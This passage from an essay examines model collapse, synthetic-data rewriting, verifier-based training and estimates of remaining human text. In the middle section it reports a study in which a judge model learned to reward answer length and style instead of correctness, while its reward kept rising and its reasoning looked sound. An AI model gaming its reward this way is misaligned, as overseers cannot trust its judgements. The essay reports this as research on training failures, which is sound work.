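| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. In the middle column, the error grows more slowly with a larger dataset, but it still grows without limit if nobody keeps the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

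Accumulation is less reassuring for rare content. The harbour report can no longer disappear, but if no model reproduces it, nine more batches reduce its share from one sentence in 10,000 to one in 100,000. In an experiment with generated faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared. The language experiment was also easy in some respects, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories in the vocabulary of a small child.

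### How little human data is enough

In June 2026, Caswell wrote on the technology site Tom's Guide that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse (*The internet is full of AI slop*, 2026). A French report from the same month, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), cites a paper in *Physical Review Letters* as its source. That paper is probably the published version of *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025).

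Jangjoo and colleagues analysed simple statistical models, such as those for coin tosses, rather than language models. They found that adding a single outside data point in each generation can be enough to prevent collapse, no matter how much data the model itself produces.

"Prevent collapse" is a weaker promise than it sounds. Suppose a model repeatedly estimates how often a coin lands heads, using a huge number of its own simulated tosses and m real ones per generation. If the true probability is q, the formula in the paper implies that the estimate keeps wandering around q with a variance of

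q(1 − q) / (2m + 1)

With a fair coin and one real toss per generation, the estimate never gets stuck at 0 or 1, but in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere in between, so the model is useless even though it has not collapsed. Keeping the typical error for a 1% event to half a percentage point takes about 200 real examples per generation. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 20,000 for the same relative accuracy. None of these numbers depends on how much synthetic data there is, so the surprising part of the result still holds. But the amount of human data needed is tiny only for common events.

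Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that the required ratio of human to synthetic data is higher than earlier work implied. Earlier bounds used the straight-line distance between distributions, which shrinks towards zero as the number of outcomes grows, even for two distributions with no outcome in common. Their measure doesn't shrink this way. For 1,000 equally likely outcomes and ordinary sampling, their theorem's bound is over two million human examples per synthetic one. The theorem proves only that this much human data is sufficient, and far less may be enough, although they present this kind of bound as a minimum.

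Two other results seem to conflict but can both be true. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference, while *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. If the synthetic data contains a systematic error, a larger corpus averages out random noise but not that error. The model then stops improving at some point, but it doesn't necessarily get worse from one generation to the next.

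Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated images, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped increasing. Schaeffer and colleagues think a runaway failure is unlikely in practice but take the loss of rare content seriously, which seems right given the arithmetic above.

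*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends always keeping some human data. Its rules of thumb allow 30% to 50% synthetic data for models that follow instructions, but no more than 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning.

### Closed and open loops

Human data can correct a model that learns from its own output, and so can a program that checks the output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) treat both as cases of a single rule in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that synthetic data improves a model only if the training loop is open. In an open loop, something besides the model's own outputs adds a signal about the task, such as a verifier, an environment in which the model acts, or a fixed rubric, while a closed loop uses only those outputs.

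The argument applies the data processing inequality to each round. Let X be the task, meaning whatever determines which answers are correct, and let Z_t be the model after t rounds. In a closed loop, the synthetic data depend on X only through Z_t, so

I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

The model's information about the task can stay the same or fall, but it can't rise. With an outside signal S, the limit becomes

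I(X; Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is what the signal adds to what the model already contains. This is only an upper limit, so a good signal makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Randomness produces different attempts, but outside information enters the training loop only through the signal that selects among them. The essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* estimates that a person who picks the best of 1,024 samples adds no more than 10 bits. A single pass-or-fail verdict adds at most one bit, when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 1% of the time, the average verdict adds only 0.08 bits, so a model can learn the most per attempt from problems it solves about half the time.

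Li and colleagues support the criterion mainly with case studies, few of which include numbers. In one, they trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether other models' answers met them. Over successive rounds of training on its own judgements, the model accepted fewer answers until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. This fits the prediction for a closed loop, but the paper doesn't give the acceptance rates.

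In another case, a judge with explicit rubrics scored 1,000 answers 16 times each, and all 16 scorings agreed on every item for only 24% of the answers. A model trained with this judge's verdicts still did well on unfamiliar tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to random errors cancelling out. The judge may have been more reliable than the 24% suggests. If each rubric had five items, a judge that erred independently on less than 2% of item scores would produce about the same figure.

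Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training without an outside check can reinforce them. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge answers in mathematics, code and logic, using correct answers from Google's Gemini models and incorrect ones from MiMo, whose models write more tersely. The judge learned to recognise length and style rather than correctness. Its training reward kept rising and its written reasoning looked as careful as before, but its accuracy on a balanced test set did not improve. More training would only have strengthened the error. Mixing the sources properly solved the problem.

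The paper also claims that models learn more efficiently from simple verdicts than from worked solutions. If a problem has 1,000 acceptable solutions, a verdict on whether an answer is acceptable can provide nearly one bit of information, whereas a verdict on whether it matches one particular solution provides about 0.01 bits. This comparison is unfair to worked solutions, because a model trained on one receives its full text, while a weak model that never produces an acceptable answer learns nothing from repeated rejections. A stronger argument for verdicts is that a model copying one solution also learns details that don't matter, which may be why training on verdicts often carries over better to new problems.

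### One round of rewriting without a verifier

Yang et al. and Roberts et al. both found that a model can gain from a corpus rewritten by a model of its own size that learned from the same corpus, although by this criterion it shouldn't.

Both of their loops had some outside help, so neither was completely closed. Roberts and colleagues, for example, also had a language model judge which version of each rewriter to use. The biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented are a cleaner counterexample, because shuffling their sentences helped even though nothing checked the results.

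Part of the explanation is that the proof for closed loops assumes everything passes through the model's parameters. A rewriter also takes the original document as input, and the next model usually trains on the originals too. The limit is then I(X; D), the information in the corpus D, and any model that has learned only part of its corpus can still improve. In the formula for open loops, the corpus itself can serve as the signal S. But Li and colleagues define openness by what a signal adds to the corpus, not to the model, so by their definition the loop is still closed.

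Limited computation explains the rest. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of attempts. With 15 independent attempts, the majority is right 79% of the time. If the model then trains on the majority answer, it can learn to give in one attempt the answer that previously took 15. This adds no information about the world, because an observer with unlimited computing power could already have worked out the more probable answer from the model's parameters. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* similarly argues that a language model trained on games by the chess program Stockfish gains computation rather than information.

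The criterion is therefore too strict as a description of what models can do. A closed loop can improve a model by helping it learn more of what its data already contain. In the smaller experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model trained on synthetic documents at first did worse than the one trained on repeated text, but it kept improving after repetition had stopped helping.

The criterion is more accurate about how long this can continue. If the model in the voting example is right in only 40% of attempts, the majority of 15 is right just 21% of the time, so training on the majority makes the mistake worse. Nothing inside the loop shows whether voting is helping or hurting. Errors can also build up in rewritten text. If every rewrite carried the 15% risk of a factual error that Yang and colleagues found in their smaller experiment, and nobody corrected the errors, a chain of five rewrites,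 each based on the last, would leave only 44% of documents free of errors. If each of the five were based on the original human text instead, 85% of the documents in each set would be free of errors, so it is better to return to the human text for every rewrite.

### What a verdict adds

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, trains on its own output with an outside check. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and learns by reinforcement learning from whether its attempts succeed. The software only identifies which attempts are correct, which lets AlphaProof train on correct proofs that no person wrote. Li and colleagues cite its result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached the silver-medal standard together with AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry.

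The formal criterion classifies AlphaProof's loop as closed, although Li and colleagues clearly intend it to count as open. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the axioms already determine the answer, so the verdict adds no Shannon information to a corpus that contains them. Classifying the loop as open requires measuring usable information instead, because the verdict is new only to a learner with limited computation.

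Some verdicts are new in a stronger sense, because no earlier text could have contained them. In SATLUTION, another system from 2025, language models rewrite the code of a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, and trial runs determine which versions to keep. Li and colleagues report that the resulting programs outperform the human-designed winners of an international competition. The language models themselves are not retrained, but the trial runs measure how fast each newly written program runs on a particular machine.

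Verified data are therefore a third source, distinct from both old text and new human writing. People still have to write the checker, and usually many of the problems, but a checker containing a small amount of outside knowledge can test any number of attempts. Progress in mathematics and programming is poor evidence that rewriting old text can outpace new writing, because much of it depends on checks that rewriting doesn't provide. Because of these checks, a shortage of text need not hold models back in those fields, where the limits are more likely to be computing power, suitable problems and the quality of the checks.

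Li and colleagues expect the supply of reliable checks to become the bottleneck. Much of what people write about has no reliable check. A proof checker can't establish how a council voted or who wrote a harbour report.

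## Whether extraction is faster than new human writing

The fourth premise is that rewriting adds more than people would write in the same time. For most prose, no verifier can supply a third source of data. The natural unit for comparing the two rates is fresh-equivalent tokens per year.

### The stock of human text

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. In the 2024 revision, they start from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. The average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they estimate that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion.

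Much of this text is too poor to use, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can train on 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then multiply by two to five to account for repeated passes, which gives an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three. Without that adjustment, the text comes to roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens. Multiplying the 300 trillion by the gain from extraction would therefore count repetition twice.

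The growth rate is harder to estimate. The amount of text on an average web page grows by 2% to 4% a year, and so does the number of internet users. Google's index has hardly grown in a decade, but between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages must be replacing the lost ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimate growth of 0% to 10% a year, a range that includes the 3% Kim and colleagues used.

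Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, which is 6% to 16% of the 3,100 trillion on the whole web, including closed platforms and private messages. Developers can't use most of that text, and the researchers calculate that even if they could, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

### How much of the new text is human

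A growing share of new text comes from language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' errors (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text a model had written or edited, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year.

The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for detector errors, which may explain part of the gap. But its figure was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) similarly classified about 35% of new websites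 as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

At the rate Visokay and colleagues report, the share of web pages without any AI text fell from about 84% to 76% in a year. Unless the web grew by more than 10%, the number of such pages also fell. A developer who keeps old crawls loses none of the old text, so their archive of human text still grows, but more slowly. If a third of new text is machine-written, growth of 5% a year becomes 3.3%, and 10% becomes 6.7%.

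Subtracting the full third is probably too much, because a reporter who has a model polish an account of last night's council meeting has still supplied a new observation. The better parts of the web also contain less AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, and Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites, compared with 27.5% on the least linked.

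### Converting a multiple into years of writing

Suppose the stock of usable text is S, new writing adds a share f each year, and extraction multiplies the value of the stock by m, once. New writing alone would reach the same value after t years, where

S(1 + f)^t = mS, so t = ln(m) / ln(1 + f)

For m = 5 and f = 5%, this gives 1.609/0.0488, or about 33 years. For f = 10%, it gives 17 years. The lower growth rates of 3.3% and 6.7% give about 49 and 25 years.

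The formula assumes that the stock of text grows by the same percentage every year. If people instead add the same number of tokens every year, the time is (m − 1)/f, which for a fivefold gain is 80 years at 5% and 40 years at 10%. On either assumption, a fivefold gain equals decades of new writing.

A fivefold gain is much less certain for large models. In the scaling law of Qin and colleagues, m is one plus the saturation ceiling. The table uses their constants for repetition, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, and its last column compares the gain with the growth in demand for text. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the 20-to-1 rule, demand for text grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.24-fold a year.

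| Parameters | m | Years of new writing at 5% | Years of new writing at 10% | Years of growth in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 5.0 | 33 | 17 | 2.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.5 | 18 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 70 billion | 1.6 | 9 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Only the first row is within the range that Qin and colleagues tested. The last row describes a model more than 1,600 times larger than their largest, so it is an extrapolation of the fitted curve and not a forecast. If the best number of passes stays near four, as Chai and Xiong found on web text, m for repetition would be a little below 4 at every size, equivalent to up to 28 years of writing at 5% growth.

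Extraction easily outpaces new writing in the first row, but only briefly in the last. Every gain covers less time in the demand column, where even a fivefold gain, worth decades of human writing, would cover only two years of growth. New writing falls much further short, since it adds only 10% a year while demand grows 124%. Extraction can therefore be faster than writing and still be much too slow for developers who want to keep scaling as before.

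### Why the multiple does not keep growing

Developers can rewrite new text as well as old, so the gains from extraction and new writing multiply. If S is the current stock of text, f is its annual growth rate from new writing, and m is the factor by which extraction multiplies its value, the effective stock after t years is mS(1 + f)^t. With m fixed, extraction raises the effective stock once, and all further growth comes from people writing more. For extraction to match new writing year after year, better methods would have to raise m by 5% or 10% annually.

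That standard isn't hard to meet for now. Yu and Xiong report that SynPro got three times as many effective tokens from a small corpus as RePro, their 2025 rewriting method. Tripling m has the same effect as 23 years of new writing at 5% annual growth. However, they measured this on their smallest model and corpus, where there is most to gain.

Training methods in general have improved quickly too. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Only part of this progress comes from using data better, but if that part were a tenth of the total on a logarithmic scale, it would amount to a gain of almost 10% a year.

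Improvements in extraction must eventually stop, because no method can extract information that the corpus doesn't contain. New writing has no such limit as long as people keep recording what happens. The limit on extraction may be far off, but nobody knows how much of the information in a large corpus today's models have failed to learn.

### What a million tokens costs

We can convert Roberts and colleagues' operation counts into dollars by assuming that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. An 80,000-word book has about 100,000 tokens.

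| Source of text | Approximate cost per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Rewriting with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 1 cent |
| Rewriting with a 100-billion-parameter model | 56 cents |
| Books at $10 each | $100 |
| Ordinary writers, typing full-time | $2,300 |
| Experts at $100 an hour, typing just as fast | $33,000 |

The figure for ordinary writers comes from a thought experiment by Villalobos and colleagues. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars, and the table assumes $200 billion. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which over a year is about half what the typists would produce. The expert figure is an illustration, since $100 an hour is an assumed wage and hardly anyone writes good worked solutions at typing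 speed.

Developers buy expert examples for the particular skills they need, so cost per token is a poor measure of their value. Book prices are easier to compare. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books in bulk"), from July 2026, describes companies that buy used books through a broker, cut off the spines, scan the pages and destroy what is left. Single orders range from 1,000 to a million books, with no preference for subject or author. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of printed books, so roughly $10 a book is a reasonable guess. A publishing executive quoted in the article gives about the same price for a permanent licence to train on a book, and calls such offers economically unattractive.

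Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The judge had ruled that scanning lawfully bought books for training was fair use, but that the pirated downloads infringed copyright. At $10 a copy, a company could in principle buy one copy of all 111 million titles in the broker's catalogue for $1.1 billion. Together they would hold about 11 trillion tokens, though many are surely unobtainable or near-duplicates. Buying these old books wouldn't add to the amount people write each year, but it would give models text they haven't been trained on, and text printed before 2022 contains almost no chatbot prose.

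Near the saturation ceiling, paraphrased text is still cheap to generate, but training on it can cost more than buying new text. In the earlier example from Qin and colleagues, when a developer goes from 36 to 84 billion tokens of paraphrase, about 360 of the added tokens equal one fresh token. Matching a million fresh tokens therefore takes 360 million paraphrased ones. Generating them with the small rewriter costs only $3.40, but training a 100-billion-parameter model on them would cost about $300, three times the price of a million tokens from books. If large models saturate in a similar way, buying books becomes cheaper than using paraphrases well before the ceiling.

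### What rewriting cannot supply

Measuring text in fresh-equivalent tokens is convenient, but it treats all text as interchangeable. A year of new writing may add only 5% to the stock, yet it contains nearly everything people have published about that year. A model can't learn the result of a 2026 council vote from any number of rewrites of a 2024 corpus.

Language changes over time, as do the events people write about. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared web training data from different years and found that vocabulary, grammar, topics and meaning all shifted. The shifts began well before 2022, so the rise of AI text can't fully explain them. An old corpus therefore becomes a worse sample of current writing each year, however thoroughly a model learns it.

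Other knowledge is missing because nobody wrote it down. The blogger willdepue observes in *A Stargate for Data* that current systems are weakest almost exactly where web coverage is thin, or where the data are private, expensive, never digitised or nonexistent. For example, a mechanic may recognise a worn bearing by its sound without ever having described it. Rewriting the repair manual with a model would not add that sound to the data, so somebody would have to record the bearing.

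Small languages have a related problem, because they have so little text that even a large gain leaves them short. If a language has 10 million tokens of usable text, a fivefold gain makes it equivalent to only 50 million. Developers can translate English text into the language, but the translator must already know it well, and the translations will mostly cover subjects that English speakers wrote about. Even Chinese is short of text by the standards of leading models. TMTPost claims that less high-quality Chinese text exists than the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scans of the books being pulped go into private databases, and the article warns that these books include local histories and works in indigenous languages, some of which may have no other surviving copies.

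Villalobos and colleagues suggest that models could instead learn from users' messages, sensors or real-world experiments. They think this will probably be necessary for AI to surpass human knowledge of the world. Such data would be new observations even if no person wrote them, so they would count as evidence against relying on old text.

### Will the "data wall" slow progress?

The "data wall" is the popular name for the point at which good human text runs out. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2024) that "there is a serious bottleneck here". Besiroglu argued that developers who run short of data can no longer scale up models efficiently, and that scaling has probably been the most important way of improving them. willdepue likewise argues that useful public text amounts to only about 300 trillion tokens, and that the internet produces far too little good new text to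 keep up with scaling.

People who doubt the data wall, many of them on internet forums, reply that developers can train on the same text more than once. If four passes over a text are nearly as good as four times as much text, developers can use 16 times as much computing under the 20-to-1 rule. On this view, developers will run out of chips or money before they run out of data, and better data methods matter mainly because they save computing.

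The numbers give this reply some support, but only in the short term. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the effective stock, including repeats, is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times the size of the largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. If computing keeps growing fivefold a year, training runs will reach that size in less than three years. After that, developers could still enlarge their models without adding text, which Villalobos and colleagues expect to be worth up to another hundredfold increase in computing before the gains level off.

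So far, the supply of chips seems to have limited AI models more than the supply of data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining to a chip shortage and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing into performance. Such a pause also postpones the data shortage.

Earlier forecasts also give reason to doubt that the present estimate is final. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. Their revision moved the likely date to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, mostly because of better methods rather than new writing. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that models could train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another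 two to five.

The revised forecast has held up better. It assumed that training sets would grow about 2.4-fold a year. In Epoch AI's list, the largest disclosed set grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. At that pace, the largest sets would reach about 150 trillion tokens by the end of 2026, the upper end of the estimate for usable text without repeats. The list, which ends in August 2025, already gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That figure may be an inference from the computing used, in which case it would include repeated and synthetic text. Leading developers often don't disclose the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit.

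The market for used books is more direct evidence that fresh text is scarce. Companies would be unlikely to buy a million books without regard to subject if they had plenty of good unused text. But Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending tens of millions of dollars a year on books is far from a reversal. Models have also kept improving quickly through 2026, helped by training on problems whose answers a program can check, so the shortage has not stopped progress.

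Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* takes a position between the two camps. Forethought expects data shortages to slow an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI) but not prevent it, because AI systems could design learning algorithms that need less data. A model trained on chess is bad at Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both, so a better algorithm developed inside a data centre would probably work on real-world tasks too. In the terms used here, such an algorithm would raise m, perhaps much faster than people write. It would still need new observations to learn anything the old text leaves out.
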